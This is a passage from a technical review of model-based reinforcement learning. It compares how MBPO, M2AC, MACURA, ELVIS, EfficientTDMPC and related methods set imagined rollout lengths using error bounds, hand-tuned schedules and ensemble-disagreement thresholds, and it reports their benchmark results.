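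Du and colleagues tested ELVIS on 14 simulated visual control tasks, with five runs each. It came first or second on every task against two established methods, TD-MPC2 (which plans with a world model but has no recurrent memory) and DreamerV3 (which has memory but does not plan at decision time). Averaged over the tasks, a horizon of 15 did much better than a horizon of 5. Performance dropped sharply when λₜ was fixed instead of changing. This supports adapting the look-ahead, but they did not test a score based only on disagreement.

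They also trained agents in simulation to spray sand evenly over a surface and moved them to a real robot without further training. Over five trials each, the surface roughness was 2.2 mm with ELVIS, 9.3 mm with DreamerV3 and 16.3 mm with TD-MPC2. ELVIS wasted 6.3% of the target volume of sand, compared with 25.1% for DreamerV3 and 47.2% for TD-MPC2. Because the three methods differ in several ways, these trials do not isolate the effect of the uncertainty score.

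Du and colleagues chose a fixed horizon partly for speed, since the software may have to recompile when the number of steps changes but not when λₜ changes.

### EfficientTDMPC: averaging over models and depths

*EfficientTDMPC* (2026) combines rollout lengths more simply, without weighting them by disagreement. Its planner builds on BMPC, a relative of TD-MPC2 that rolls out a single dynamics model and applies the value function only at the end. EfficientTDMPC instead uses several dynamics models and applies the value function at every depth of each rollout. It averages the estimates over the models and depths, so a mistake in any one rollout has less influence on the plan.

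In *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis that includes the method, Evers (2026) explains that the agent regularly replans from stored states to create fresh training targets for its policy. During this replanning, the agent subtracts a penalty for disagreement from each plan's score. A constant β, separate from the one in ELVIS, sets the size of the penalty.

Evers tested the method on 35 simulated control tasks, with at least three runs each. The method had the best overall results of those compared on two sets of hard tasks, and matched the best on a set of easier ones. The disagreement penalty produced a statistically significant gain, as did training the networks more often for each real step. Neither adding the dynamics ensemble nor averaging over depths did so on its own. The ensemble may still be useful, though, because the penalty needs it to estimate uncertainty.

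The best size of the penalty varied between tasks. Evers compared β values of 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30 on three of them. A moderate penalty helped a humanoid robot walk and had mixed effects on a reaching task. The larger values made a dog run worse.

EfficientTDMPC still has a fixed maximum depth. Evers argues that the planner should choose its depth together with its actions, weighing a higher predicted return against greater uncertainty, but leaves this to future work. The thesis includes an initial check that tracks the weights on different depths as the planner searches from a single state in the reaching task.

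## MBPO: a rollout length argued from an error bound and set by a schedule

In STEVE, imagined steps change only the value function's training targets, and the states it trains on are real. MBPO also trains on imagined states, so longer rollouts move its training data further from the agent's real experience. Janner and colleagues derived a bound relating rollout length to the agent's return in the real environment, but they set the length by hand in their experiments.

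### How MBPO learns from imagined data

MBPO stores real and imagined transitions separately. It works as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on the real transitions. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Take one action in the real environment with the current policy, and store the result.
3. Pick 400 real states at random from the store. From each one, run a k-step rollout with the current policy, drawing a random ensemble member at every step. Store the imagined transitions.
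4. Update the policy and the value function 20 to 40 times on imagined transitions.
5. Go back to step 2, retraining the ensemble at regular intervals.

Step 4 uses soft actor-critic (SAC), the model-free method that Chua and colleagues compared with PETS. SAC trains a critic, Q(s, a), to estimate the return after taking action a in state s. It also trains a policy to favor actions with high estimated returns, while keeping some randomness so that the agent continues to explore.

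The critic learns from one transition at a time. Its target is the reward plus γ times its own estimate of the next state's value, with an added entropy bonus. The rollout length k therefore affects which states the agent trains from but not the form of the target, unlike in value expansion. If k is 1, every imagined transition starts from a real state, and only the action and its outcome are new. The model predicts the starting states of 14 in every 15 imagined transitions when k is 15.

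Some earlier methods started every rollout at the beginning of the task, so they needed very long rollouts to practise the later parts. Many researchers who used these methods shortened the tasks to make this feasible. With branched rollouts, an agent can start from a real state at step 800 and practise what happens next. Short rollouts also provide plenty of data, since MBPO generates 400 imagined transitions for every real one even with k = 1.

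### What the error bound implies for k

The bound applies to an agent that has changed its policy since it collected its data. It depends on two total variation distances. The model error ε_m is the average distance between the predicted and true distributions of outcomes, on data from the old policy. The policy change ε_π is the largest distance, over all states, between the old and new policies' action distributions.

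Theorem 4.2 in Janner and colleagues' paper guarantees that

real return ≥ branched return − 2R × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + 2ε_π/(1 − γ) + k(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ)]

where R is the largest possible reward. (The published version splits the first term in two.) The branched return comes from a mixed trajectory, in which the old policy acts in the real environment up to some point and the new policy then acts in the model for k steps.

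The expression in square brackets limits how much the branched return can overstate the true return. The first term arises because rollouts start from states the old policy reached. This matters less as the new policy takes more steps, so the term shrinks as k grows. The last term grows with k because each model step can add error.

To find the best k, we can compare a rollout of k steps with one of k + 1. The extra step lowers the first term by γᵏε_π/(1 − γ) and raises the last term by (ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1 − γ). The total change is

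(ε_m + 2ε_π − γᵏε_π)/(1 − γ)

Since γᵏ is at most 1, this is always positive, so every extra step weakens the guarantee. The best choice is therefore k = 0, which means not using the model at all, as Janner and colleagues point out.

The problem is the 2ε_π in the last term. The agent knows the model's error only on the old policy's data, so the proof assumes that the error could be much larger where the new policy goes. Theorem 4.3 avoids this assumption by using ε_m′, the model's error under the new policy:

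real return ≥ branched return − 2R × [γᵏε_π/(1 − γ)² + kε_m′/(1 − γ)]

An extra step now changes the brackets by (ε_m′ − γᵏε_π)/(1 − γ). This is negative while γᵏ is larger than ε_m′/ε_π, so k should grow until γᵏ falls to that ratio. With γ = 0.99, this gives:

| ε_m′/ε_π | Best k | Reduction in the bracketed error compared with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | 11 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 69 | 16% |
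| 0.1 | 230 | 67% |

Rollouts therefore help only if the model's error is smaller than the change in the policy. If the policy has barely changed, the old data already show what it would do, so rollouts add little.

ε_m′ isn't known in advance, so Janner and colleagues approximate it as ε_m plus ε_π times a slope. The slope is the rate at which the model's error rises as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. Suppose ε_m is 0.04 and the slope is 0.3. If ε_π is 0.2, then ε_m′ is 0.1, the ratio ε_m′/ε_π is 0.5 and the best k is 69. If ε_π is 0.05, then ε_m′ is 0.055, the ratio is 1.1 and the best k is 0. Any slope of 1 or more makes the best k 0, which rules out using the model. For choosing k, Theorem 4.2 is equivalent to assuming a slope of 2.

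The researchers trained several models on different amounts of data from one policy. They then kept improving the policy without retraining the models, and measured each model's loss. The loss rose as the policy changed, but more slowly for models with more training data. This supports using the model, and using it more as data accumulate. The experiment doesn't give a slope that fits the formula, because it measured training loss and used a different distance between policies (the KL divergence) from the one in the formula.

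Even with the right inputs, the bound would usually be too loose to guarantee anything useful. Suppose γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε_π is 0.1 and ε_m′ is 0.05. The bound is then tightest at k = 69, where it subtracts about 1,690 from the branched return. Returns in this task can only lie between 0 and 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. It is this loose because the proof has to cover environments where a single different step separates two trajectories permanently, whereas a walking robot can often recover from a small deviation.

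Total variation distance is also a problem because it ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. In a deterministic environment with continuous states, even a narrow Gaussian prediction centred on the true next state is at distance 1 from the true outcome. The ratio ε_m′/ε_π is then at least 1, so Theorem 4.3 again gives k = 0. The theorem is better read as an argument that k should depend on model error and policy change than as a formula for computing k.

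Ensemble disagreement doesn't appear in either theorem, and each of the two errors is a single value for the whole task. A later method, MACURA, uses a local version of the bound.

### Schedules set by hand

Janner and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 4.3 does not directly suggest an algorithm. They take from it the general idea of using short rollouts, and choose a schedule for each task:

| Task | Rollout length | Epochs over which it grows |
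|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1 | Constant |
| Half-cheetah | 1 | Constant |
| Walker2d (two-legged walker) | 1 | Constant |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 1 to 15 | 20 to 100 |
| Ant | 1 to 25 | 20 to 100 |
| Humanoid | 1 to 25 | 20 to 300 |

On the larger tasks, an epoch is 1,000 real steps. The rollout length stays at its starting value at first, then rises linearly to its final value and stays there. At epoch 60, for example, rollouts have 8 steps on Hopper, 13 on Ant and about 4 on Humanoid.

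It is hard to see how these lengths could follow from the bound. With γ = 0.99, a length of 1 is best only if ε_m′/ε_π is between 0.99 and 1, while a length of 25 requires a ratio of about 0.78. For a length of 1 to remain best on half-cheetah, the ratio would have to stay between 0.99 and 1 for all 400 epochs of training, even as the model received more data.

Lengthening rollouts during training fits the finding that models generalise better with more data. But the schedule depends only on the epoch number, so the rollout length k would increase in the same way if the model were getting worse. In the code published with *Model-Based Policy Optimization*, the schedule is a list of four numbers: the epochs where growth starts and ends, and the rollout lengths at those two points. For a new task, the designer must also write a function that detects when an episode is over, for example because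 the robot has fallen.

Both *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* (2020) and *Model Based Residual Policy Learning with Applications to Antenna Control* (2022) lengthen Hopper rollouts until epoch 150 instead of MBPO's 100, so at epoch 100 their rollouts have about 10 steps rather than 15. Later work has tuned the schedule automatically.

### Length tests on Hopper

Janner and colleagues compared MBPO with five other methods, running each experiment five times. On tasks including Ant, MBPO learned much faster than the model-free methods, and its final performance was similar to theirs. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience, and Walker2d from 40 minutes.

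An experiment on Hopper tested how much of MBPO's learning speed came from making many updates for each real step. SAC with equally many updates but no model learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC, which suggests that the model-generated data mattered.

Among the rollout lengths tested, the schedule from 1 to 15 steps worked best. A constant length of 1 kept much of the benefit and beat recent methods that ran longer rollouts from the start of the task. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse than shorter ones, even though the researchers judged the model accurate enough for them. At 500 steps, the model was too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively.

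The researchers attribute the advantage of short rollouts to compounding error. Compounding error explains the failure at 500 steps better than the result at 200. If the model was still accurate enough at 200 steps, a rule that ended rollouts only when predictions became unreliable would have let them run too long. Similarly, Palenicek and colleagues later found that in value expansion, even an exact model brought little benefit beyond about 5 steps.

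MBPO also beat STEVE in the main comparison, but the two methods build on different model-free algorithms. To compare ways of using the model more fairly, Janner and colleagues added value expansion to SAC and varied the number of imagined steps. Value expansion improved SAC, and a single imagined step was again surprisingly competitive. In preliminary experiments, adding value expansion to MBPO did not improve performance further.

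A trained Hopper policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated, so the policy did not seem to exploit the model's mistakes. "When to Trust Your Model" suggests that short rollouts gave it little opportunity to do so. Replaying one 450-step action sequence 1,000 times in the model produced predictions that spread out and gradually lost the regular hopping motion.

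On the other tasks, returns in the model tended to be lower than real returns, whereas model exploitation would make them higher. But a model that underestimates rewards can also mislead an agent badly, as later experiments showed.

### Failures on a second benchmark

The tasks above come from OpenAI Gym, a standard set of test environments. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) tested MBPO on six Gym tasks and on 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, another standard set. Many tasks in the two sets are similar, and both sets run on the MuJoCo physics engine. The paper's version of MBPO ran about 40 times faster than the original and kept k at 1 throughout. In Gym, it learned as efficiently as the original did with longer rollouts, and did better than SAC.

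In the Control Suite, MBPO failed to improve on a random policy in six of the 15 tasks, while SAC learned all six. In a follow-up, the researchers count seven failures. On the other tasks, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC or at about the same speed. A second Dyna-style method, ALM, also failed on the six tasks but learned well when the researchers removed its imagined data. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil acknowledge that not every Dyna-style method has this problem, since DreamerV3 performs very well in the Control Suite.

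Compounding error can't explain these failures, since each rollout has only one step. Any k above 0 includes that step. A schedule such as MBPO's can delay longer rollouts, but it relies on one-step rollouts being safe from the start.

The model's one-step predictions were often poor. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured the model's error on its training data as a percentage of the size of the correct answer, so a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 100%. The error settled well below 25% on the Gym tasks. On the failed Control Suite tasks it settled above 25%, and on the two that use a hopper it was above 100%.

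The researchers tried several remedies:

- **Less imagined data.** By default, imagined transitions make up 95% of each training batch. On hopper-stand and humanoid-stand, where a robot has to stand up, returns fell as this share rose. On humanoid-stand, even a small share did severe damage.
- **Different settings.** They tried 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on the same two tasks, varying the size of the networks, the learning rate and how often the model was retrained. Some reduced the model's error, but none gave consistently good results.
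- **A perfect model.** They replaced the learned model with the simulator on six tasks. This allowed the agent to learn where it had previously failed, but on four of the six it still didn't learn more efficiently than SAC.
- **Resetting the networks.** Neural networks can lose their ability to learn after many updates on changing data. Resetting MBPO's policy and critic every 20,000 steps let it overtake ordinary SAC on both tasks with a four-legged robot. On most tasks, however, SAC did much better than MBPO when both had resets.

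The researchers also compared the two benchmarks. Gym ends many episodes early, for instance when a robot falls, but the Control Suite does not. They cite an earlier experiment in which removing early termination from Gym's Hopper made MBPO fail. But MBPO did fairly well on walking tasks in the Control Suite, so early termination cannot be the whole explanation.

In 2025, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil closed much of the performance gap with two changes to how the model is trained. A year earlier, they had concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not close it.

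### Two faults in the model's training

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*, compared Gym's Walker2d, where MBPO worked, with humanoid-stand, where it failed. An agent that learns badly also collects bad data, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. They therefore gave the model data from successful SAC agents and released it gradually, as if MBPO were collecting it.

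On humanoid-stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero even when real rewards were much higher. MBPO trains each network to predict the reward together with the change in every state variable. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers argue that the difference in scale between rewards and state changes keeps the network from learning the rewards properly. The critic learns mostly from imagined transitions, so it comes to expect almost no reward from any action. In the earlier experiments, its estimates sometimes fell to around −100 million.

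The researchers corrected this by rescaling each target with its own mean and standard deviation in the stored data. The error in predicted rewards fell almost to zero, and MBPO began to learn humanoid-stand, though still not as well as SAC.

The remaining problem was the predicted variance σ², which was much higher on humanoid-stand than on Walker2d. MBPO draws each imagined state from the predicted bell curve, so a large variance adds noise to the training data. The simulator is deterministic, so this variance did not come from randomness in the environment. Like many models, MBPO's predicts the change from the current state, s′ − s, because most state variables change little in one step. When the researchers had it predict s′ directly, the variance dropped sharply.

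The researchers combined both changes in a method called FTFL ("Fixing That Free Lunch") and tested it on the seven tasks where MBPO had failed, with six runs for each:

| Tasks | MBPO | With both changes |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid: stand, walk, run | No better than a random policy | Better than SAC |
| Quadruped: walk, run | No better than a random policy | Better than SAC |
| Hopper: stand, hop | No better than a random policy | Still worse than SAC |

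Rescaling alone improved results modestly, and predicting s′ alone barely helped. The corrected version did as well as the original on six Gym tasks, so the changes did not improve results on one benchmark at the expense of the other.

On the hopper tasks, part of the remaining difficulty comes from a touch sensor, whose reading jumps when the foot meets the ground. A single bell curve cannot represent such a jump well. If the force is equally likely to be 0 or 10, the curve is centred on 5, which never occurs. Without the sensor, the corrected MBPO matched SAC on hopper-stand, but not on hopper-hop.

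These results show that the learned model caused many of the failures, but they don't explain the earlier experiment with the simulator. The simulator is a perfect model and has neither fault, yet MBPO still failed to beat SAC on four of six tasks when using it.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested whether uncertainty estimates could have protected the agent. On humanoid-stand, they ran one-step versions of M2AC and MACURA, two descendants of MBPO that use ensemble disagreement to reject imagined data. Both methods failed with MBPO's original model and learned with the corrected one. They did not tune either method extensively, so better settings might have helped. But every network in the ensemble learns from the same badly scaled targets, so the networks plausibly share an error that disagreement would not reveal.

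## M2AC and MACURA: ending rollouts where the ensemble disagrees

M2AC (masked model-based actor-critic) and MACURA (model-based actor-critic with uncertainty-aware rollout adaption) keep MBPO's ensemble, branched rollouts and SAC learner, but use ensemble disagreement to choose which imagined transitions the agent trains on. M2AC keeps a fixed share of the transitions, those with the least disagreement. MACURA ends a rollout when disagreement reaches a threshold.

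### The bound behind M2AC

Pan, He and colleagues (2020) introduced M2AC in *Trust the Model When It Is Confident* to address two weaknesses they saw in MBPO's error bound. The bound penalises any policy far from the old one, even if the model is almost perfect. And when the average model error is large, as it usually is early in training, the bound gives the agent no way to use the parts of the model that are already accurate.

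Their own bound concerns a "masked rollout". A mask M(s, a) is 1 for the states and actions where the agent may use the model and 0 for all others. The trajectory starts in the model and stays there until it first meets a pair with a mask of 0. From then on it follows the real environment. Nobody can place a robot in an imagined state, so this trajectory exists only in the theory. Theorem 2 in the paper guarantees that

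Q(s, a) ≥ Q_mask(s, a) − [2R/(1 − γ)] × ε × Σₜ γᵗw(t)

Here Q is the real return after taking action a in state s, Q_mask is the return of the masked rollout, and R is the largest possible reward. The model error ε is the largest total variation distance between model and environment among state-action pairs with a mask of 1. The weight w(t) is the probability that the trajectory is still in the model at step t.

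A good mask can tighten this bound by excluding badly predicted pairs, which lowers ε, or by ending the model rollout sooner, which lowers w(t). Pan and colleagues consider ε too hard to control because the agent doesn't know the true dynamics. They control w instead, by fixing the share of imagined transitions that the agent keeps.

### How M2AC scores and ranks transitions

M2AC scores each transition by comparing the ensemble member that produced it with the rest of the ensemble. As in MBPO, the agent draws a random member k and samples the next state and reward from that member's Gaussian. It then merges the other members' Gaussians into one, with the mean μ₋ₖ and total variance σ₋ₖ² of their averaged forecast. The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two Gaussians, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For a single state variable it is

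u = log(σ₋ₖ/σₖ) + [σₖ² + (μₖ − μ₋ₖ)²]/(2σ₋ₖ²) − 1/2

Pan and colleagues call this the one-versus-rest score. It is 0 when the two Gaussians are identical.

Suppose four members predict that a robot will be at position 1.0 and a fifth predicts 2.0, all with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the agent draws the fifth member, the score is 12.5. If it draws one of the other four, the score is about 0.6, because the fifth member's prediction widens the merged Gaussian. The same state and action can therefore get very different scores depending on the draw. This makes some sense because the score applies to the prediction that the agent would train on. But if only the fifth member is right, the correct prediction is the one M2AC is most likely to discard.

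At each step, M2AC ranks the new transitions from a batch of rollouts and keeps those with the lowest scores. If the maximum rollout length H is 1, it keeps half. For larger H, it keeps a fraction (H − h)/(2(H + 1)) at step h, counting from 0. This fraction shrinks as the rollout goes on and averages 25%.

Pan and colleagues tried two ways of treating a rejected transition. In hard-stop mode, the rollout ends there. In non-stop mode, every rollout continues to H steps, and the agent just leaves the rejected transitions out of its training data. With 1,000 rollouts and a maximum length of 4, the two modes keep these numbers of transitions:

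| Model step | Share kept | Kept in non-stop mode | Kept in hard-stop mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 300 | 120 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 200 | 24 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 100 | 2 |

Non-stop mode computes 4,000 model steps and keeps 1,000 transitions. Hard-stop mode computes about 1,540 steps and keeps about 550.

In hard-stop mode, the schedule of shares also fixes how many rollouts there are of each length, and disagreement determines only which rollouts last longest. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 600 contribute no transitions, 280 contribute one, 96 contribute two, 22 contribute three and 2 contribute all four.

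Because M2AC ranks predictions, it keeps the same share of them however bad the model is. If all 1,000 predictions at the first step are wrong, M2AC still keeps 400 of them, and if all are right, it still discards 600. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.05. If every rollout stays in the model for four steps, the bound subtracts about 39 from the imagined return. With the hard-stop shares, it subtracts about 5.4 on average. But if the model is so poor that ε is 1 even among the transitions M2AC keeps, the bound subtracts about 109, more than the largest possible return of 100.

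The masked rollout in Theorem 2 matches hard-stop mode, because it never returns to the model after leaving it. In non-stop mode, the agent may reject the second transition of a rollout and train on the third, which starts from an unreliably predicted state. This may do little harm, because an accurate prediction can be useful to SAC's critic even if its starting state is unlikely.

M2AC also subtracts a penalty from the reward of every imagined transition it keeps. In the theory, the penalty is ε × 2R/(1 − γ), or 200ε in the example above. In the experiments, it is 0.001 times the one-versus-rest score, so even a score of 12.5 reduces the reward by only 0.0125.

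### M2AC's results with long rollouts and noisy actions

In 2020, Pan and colleagues compared M2AC with MBPO, STEVE, SAC and PPO on four simulated control tasks, with seven runs each. They tested maximum rollout lengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10 for all three model-based methods, because in a real application the designer wouldn't know the best length in advance.

With a rollout length of 1, M2AC and MBPO performed about equally well. As rollouts got longer, MBPO's returns fell rapidly, while M2AC could benefit from the extra steps. STEVE did worse than MBPO when each used its best length, but better when rollouts were long. M2AC matched the best model-free method with about a fifth as much real data.

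These results suggest that filtering or weighting by uncertainty makes the choice of maximum length matter less. They don't show that M2AC improves on a well-chosen schedule, because the comparison left out the schedules that Janner and colleagues had tuned for each task.

The researchers then added random noise to the robot's actions to make the environment less predictable, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. They trained each agent for only 25,000 steps on half-cheetah and 50,000 on Walker2d, with ten runs each. On half-cheetah, M2AC performed well at every rollout length, even with the most noise. On Walker2d, its returns fell as rollouts got longer, but MBPO learned almost nothing there.

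They used the noisiest half-cheetah task to test M2AC's parts separately:

- **Share kept.** Performance changed little with the share, except that keeping 90% of transitions hurt long rollouts.
- **Reward penalty.** A coefficient of 0.001 worked better than 0.01 or no penalty. Pan and colleagues suggest that the policy exploits the model if the penalty is too small, and makes too little use of it if the penalty is too large.
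- **Uncertainty score.** The one-versus-rest score beat a comparison with the whole ensemble, and also beat a score based on how likely the ensemble considered the sampled transition.
- **Rejected transitions.** Non-stop mode worked better than hard-stop mode, which the researchers attribute to its more varied training data.

The main experiments used non-stop mode because it worked better, so every rollout ran for the full H steps. M2AC made long rollouts usable by discarding three quarters of the imagined transitions, more of them from later steps. It didn't adapt the rollout length, so the designer still had to choose H.

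### A driving agent that computes its rollout length

Wu, Huang and Lv (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, used ensemble variance to set the length directly. Their agent learned to steer a simulated car from camera images. Before each rollout, it computed the variance σ² of five models' predictions at the starting state and set the length to

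k = k_base − ωσ²

The designer chooses both constants. If k_base is 6 and ω is 10, for example, a variance of 0.1 gives a five-step rollout and a variance of 0.4 gives a two-step rollout. At the car's initial position, the computed length varied widely but generally rose during training, up to a maximum of 6.

Wu and colleagues report that this agent learned 42.8% more efficiently than SAC, measured by how many episodes each needed to reach the same reward. Among agents with fixed rollout lengths, only the one with one-step rollouts learned faster than SAC, and longer rollouts did worse. The adaptive agent and SAC performed about equally well in driving tests after training.

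The formula uses only the variance at the starting state, so a five-step rollout continues even if its second step leads to an unfamiliar state.

### MACURA's certain region

In *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024) object that MBPO's schedule treats the model as equally accurate everywhere after a given amount of training. They propose MACURA, which checks ensemble disagreement at every step and ends each rollout when it leaves the part of the state space where the model is accurate enough.

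Their Theorem 4.1 compares two trajectories that start from the same state and follow the same policy, one in the model and one in the real environment. Both end just before either of them leaves a chosen region. If Δ is the largest total variation distance between model and environment in that region, and T is the last step, then

real return ≥ imagined return − 2R × Σₜ γᵗ(t + 1)Δ

where the sum runs from t = 0 to T, and both returns count only the rewards in this period. The factor t + 1 appears because each step can add an error of up to Δ to the errors from earlier steps. The following table gives the size of the subtracted term when rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99 and Δ is 0.01:

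| Steps in the region | Largest possible return | Amount subtracted | Share of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 1.0 | 11% |
| 20 | 18.2 | 3.7 | 20% |
| 100 | 63.4 | 53.6 | 85% |

MACURA also caps rollouts at 10 steps, because staying where the model is accurate does not by itself justify a very long rollout.

This bound covers only the difference between the model and the environment during the rollout. Unlike MBPO's Theorem 4.3, it has no term that shrinks as rollouts get longer, so it leaves out the benefit of training on states that the current policy would reach. Choosing the rollout length from this bound alone would always give the shortest rollout. Frauenknecht and colleagues argue separately that the benefits of longer rollouts outweigh the risk of model exploitation as long as a rollout stays inside the region.

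The agent cannot apply the theorem directly because it can't determine when the real trajectory would have left the region, and it can't compute Δ. MACURA therefore checks only the imagined trajectory and uses ensemble disagreement u in place of Δ. The certain region consists of the states where u(s, a) is below a threshold κ for the actions that the current policy chooses. If u reaches κ at some step, the agent discards that transition and ends the rollout.

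### Measuring disagreement between pairs

The disagreement measure u is the average geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence over all pairs of ensemble members (21 pairs for seven networks). For each pair, MACURA constructs an intermediate Gaussian whose precision (1 divided by the variance) is the average of the two members' precisions. Its mean is the average of their means, weighted by precision. The pair's divergence is the average of the KL divergences from each member's Gaussian to the intermediate one.

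If the two Gaussians have the same variance s² and their means are a distance d apart, the divergence is d²/(8s²). In the earlier example, where four members predict a position of 1.0 and one predicts 2.0, four of the ten pairs disagree. Each of those four has a divergence of 1/(8 × 0.04) = 3.125, so the average over all ten pairs is 1.25. This average is the same whichever member supplies the next state, whereas the one-versus-rest score was either 0.6 or 12.5.

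The measure has a simple formula for Gaussians, so the agent can compute it quickly for every imagined transition. In tests on a simulated pendulum, Frauenknecht and colleagues found that it followed the model's true error more closely than the one-versus-rest score did.

The same distance between the means gives a larger divergence when the predicted noise is smaller. A distance of 0.1 gives a divergence of 0.125 if both standard deviations are 0.1, but 12.5 if both are 0.01. When the Gaussians treat the state variables as independent, the divergences for the individual variables add up, so a robot with many joints can have much larger values than a pendulum. This makes it hard to choose one value of κ for every task.

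### A threshold that follows the model's uncertainty

MACURA calculates κ from the ensemble's disagreement on the first step of each rollout. This step starts from a real state in the agent's stored data, where the model should be relatively accurate. In each round, the agent starts a few hundred rollouts in parallel and finds the 95% quantile of their first-step disagreement, the value that 95% of the rollouts do not exceed. It averages this quantile over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scale factor ξ to get κ.

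Suppose ξ is 2 and the ensemble improves over four rounds:

| Round | 95% quantile in this round | Average so far | Threshold κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 300 |
| 3 | 60 | 120 | 240 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 200 |

The threshold is loose early in training, when the model is uncertain almost everywhere. In round 1 the agent would train on a transition with a disagreement of 350, which it would reject in round 4. At this stage, the threshold acts much like a ranking. If ξ were 1, κ would equal the quantile in the first round, so about 95% of the first steps would pass however bad the model was.

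MACURA's rule becomes less like a ranking as training continues, because its threshold κ includes the average from earlier rounds. If disagreement suddenly rose far above its past level, MACURA could reject every transition in a round, which M2AC's ranking never does. If disagreement falls, κ falls more slowly. In round 4 of the example, κ is five times the current quantile, although ξ is only 2.

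This delay may help rollouts get longer as the model improves. Suppose disagreement at successive steps of a rollout is 10, 20, 40 and 80, and κ is 50. The rollout keeps the first three transitions. If a better model halves all four values and κ also halves, to 25, the rollout still keeps three. If κ falls only to 45, it keeps all four.

Zymla and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping their threshold fixed after the warm-up, so rollouts lengthen as uncertainty falls. During this training, no policy is present to exploit the model's mistakes. They also tried looser thresholds, based on the disagreement four, six or eight steps ahead instead of two. The two-step threshold gave the lowest prediction error over 32 steps and the shortest rollouts. But when they replaced the ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, rollouts mostly stayed at the four-step minimum unless the dropout rate was very high.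 A rule for setting the threshold may therefore fail with a different uncertainty estimate.

### MACURA's benchmark results

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested MACURA on half-cheetah, Walker2d, Hopper, Ant and Humanoid, with five runs each. On most tasks it learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC and reached higher final returns. The difference was especially large on Ant and Humanoid. MACURA also matched or exceeded SAC's final performance. On half-cheetah with noisy actions, it beat MBPO and M2AC at all three noise levels Pan and colleagues had used.

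Some of this advantage came from better exploration. In the main comparison, MACURA added pink noise (random variation that is correlated from one step to the next) to its actions in the real environment, while MBPO and M2AC acted without added noise. MACURA was still the strongest on most tasks when none of the methods used added noise. But pink noise generally improved MBPO too, and on some tasks MBPO with pink noise and a tuned schedule could compete with MACURA.

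The comparison with M2AC is less reliable. Pan and colleagues had not released their code, so the MACURA researchers wrote their own version of M2AC. They struggled to make it stable, despite spending more time tuning it than any other method. On Humanoid, it also used smaller networks than MACURA. In the MACURA tests, MBPO with tuned schedules was competitive with M2AC, while Pan and colleagues had found M2AC clearly better than MBPO with long rollouts of fixed length.

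On Walker2d, MBPO's average rollout length was always 1, and M2AC's stayed constant because it ranks transitions and rejects a fixed share at each step. MACURA's rollouts started short and became longer as the model improved. Early in training, the transitions MACURA kept had much lower average uncertainty than those of the other two methods.

Shorter rollouts produce less training data, so MACURA makes fewer policy updates when its store of imagined transitions is less full. On Walker2d, MBPO and M2AC made a constant 30 updates per real step, while MACURA made fewer than that early in training and slightly more than 40 towards the end. Raising MBPO and M2AC to 40 updates per step did not give stable results, so the extra updates alone don't explain MACURA's advantage.

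### Replacing MACURA's parts with M2AC's

To find out what made the difference, Frauenknecht and colleagues changed one part of MACURA at a time on Humanoid:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| M2AC's ranking instead of the threshold | Much lower returns |
| One-versus-rest score instead of the pairwise measure | Returns reached about 7,000, then learning diverged |
| κ fixed at 300 or at 150 | Learning became unstable, at a different stage for each value |
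| A constant 20 policy updates per real step | Moderately lower returns |
| No exploration noise | Much lower returns |

The first result is the most direct evidence that a threshold works better than a ranking, because the rest of the algorithm stayed the same, but it comes from one task and five runs.

A threshold also depends more on the quality of the uncertainty measure than a ranking does. M2AC learned only slightly faster and varied a little less between runs when it used the pairwise measure. A ranking uses only the order of the scores, so it still works if they are all ten times too high, whereas a fixed threshold does not. MACURA's moving threshold can correct for the overall scale, but not for scores that are too low in particular places. On the pendulum, for example, the one-versus-rest score was low around the upright position even though the model was inaccurate there.

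MACURA also worked with two simpler measures, though both gave weaker results than the pairwise measure. One was based on the variance of the ensemble members' means, and the other also included their predicted variances.

The runs with fixed thresholds support letting κ change during training. In the standard runs, κ started high and fell. Frauenknecht and colleagues suggest that rough data are enough to learn a first policy but that refining it requires more accurate data. They attribute the instability with fixed thresholds to model exploitation.

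Neither rule helped when MBPO's model underestimated the rewards on humanoid-stand. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil note that M2AC's reward penalty did not correct this, and subtracting a penalty can only lower the rewards further. They also found that MACURA still accepted harmful transitions with the value of ξ that had worked on the Gym version of Humanoid.

### What the designer still chooses

The designer sets ξ separately for each task. Frauenknecht and colleagues used 5 for Humanoid, 0.3 for Walker2d and 30 for Hopper, but kept the 95% quantile and the 10-step cap the same on every task. On Humanoid, a fairly wide range of ξ worked well, which makes ξ easier to tune than a full schedule of rollout lengths.

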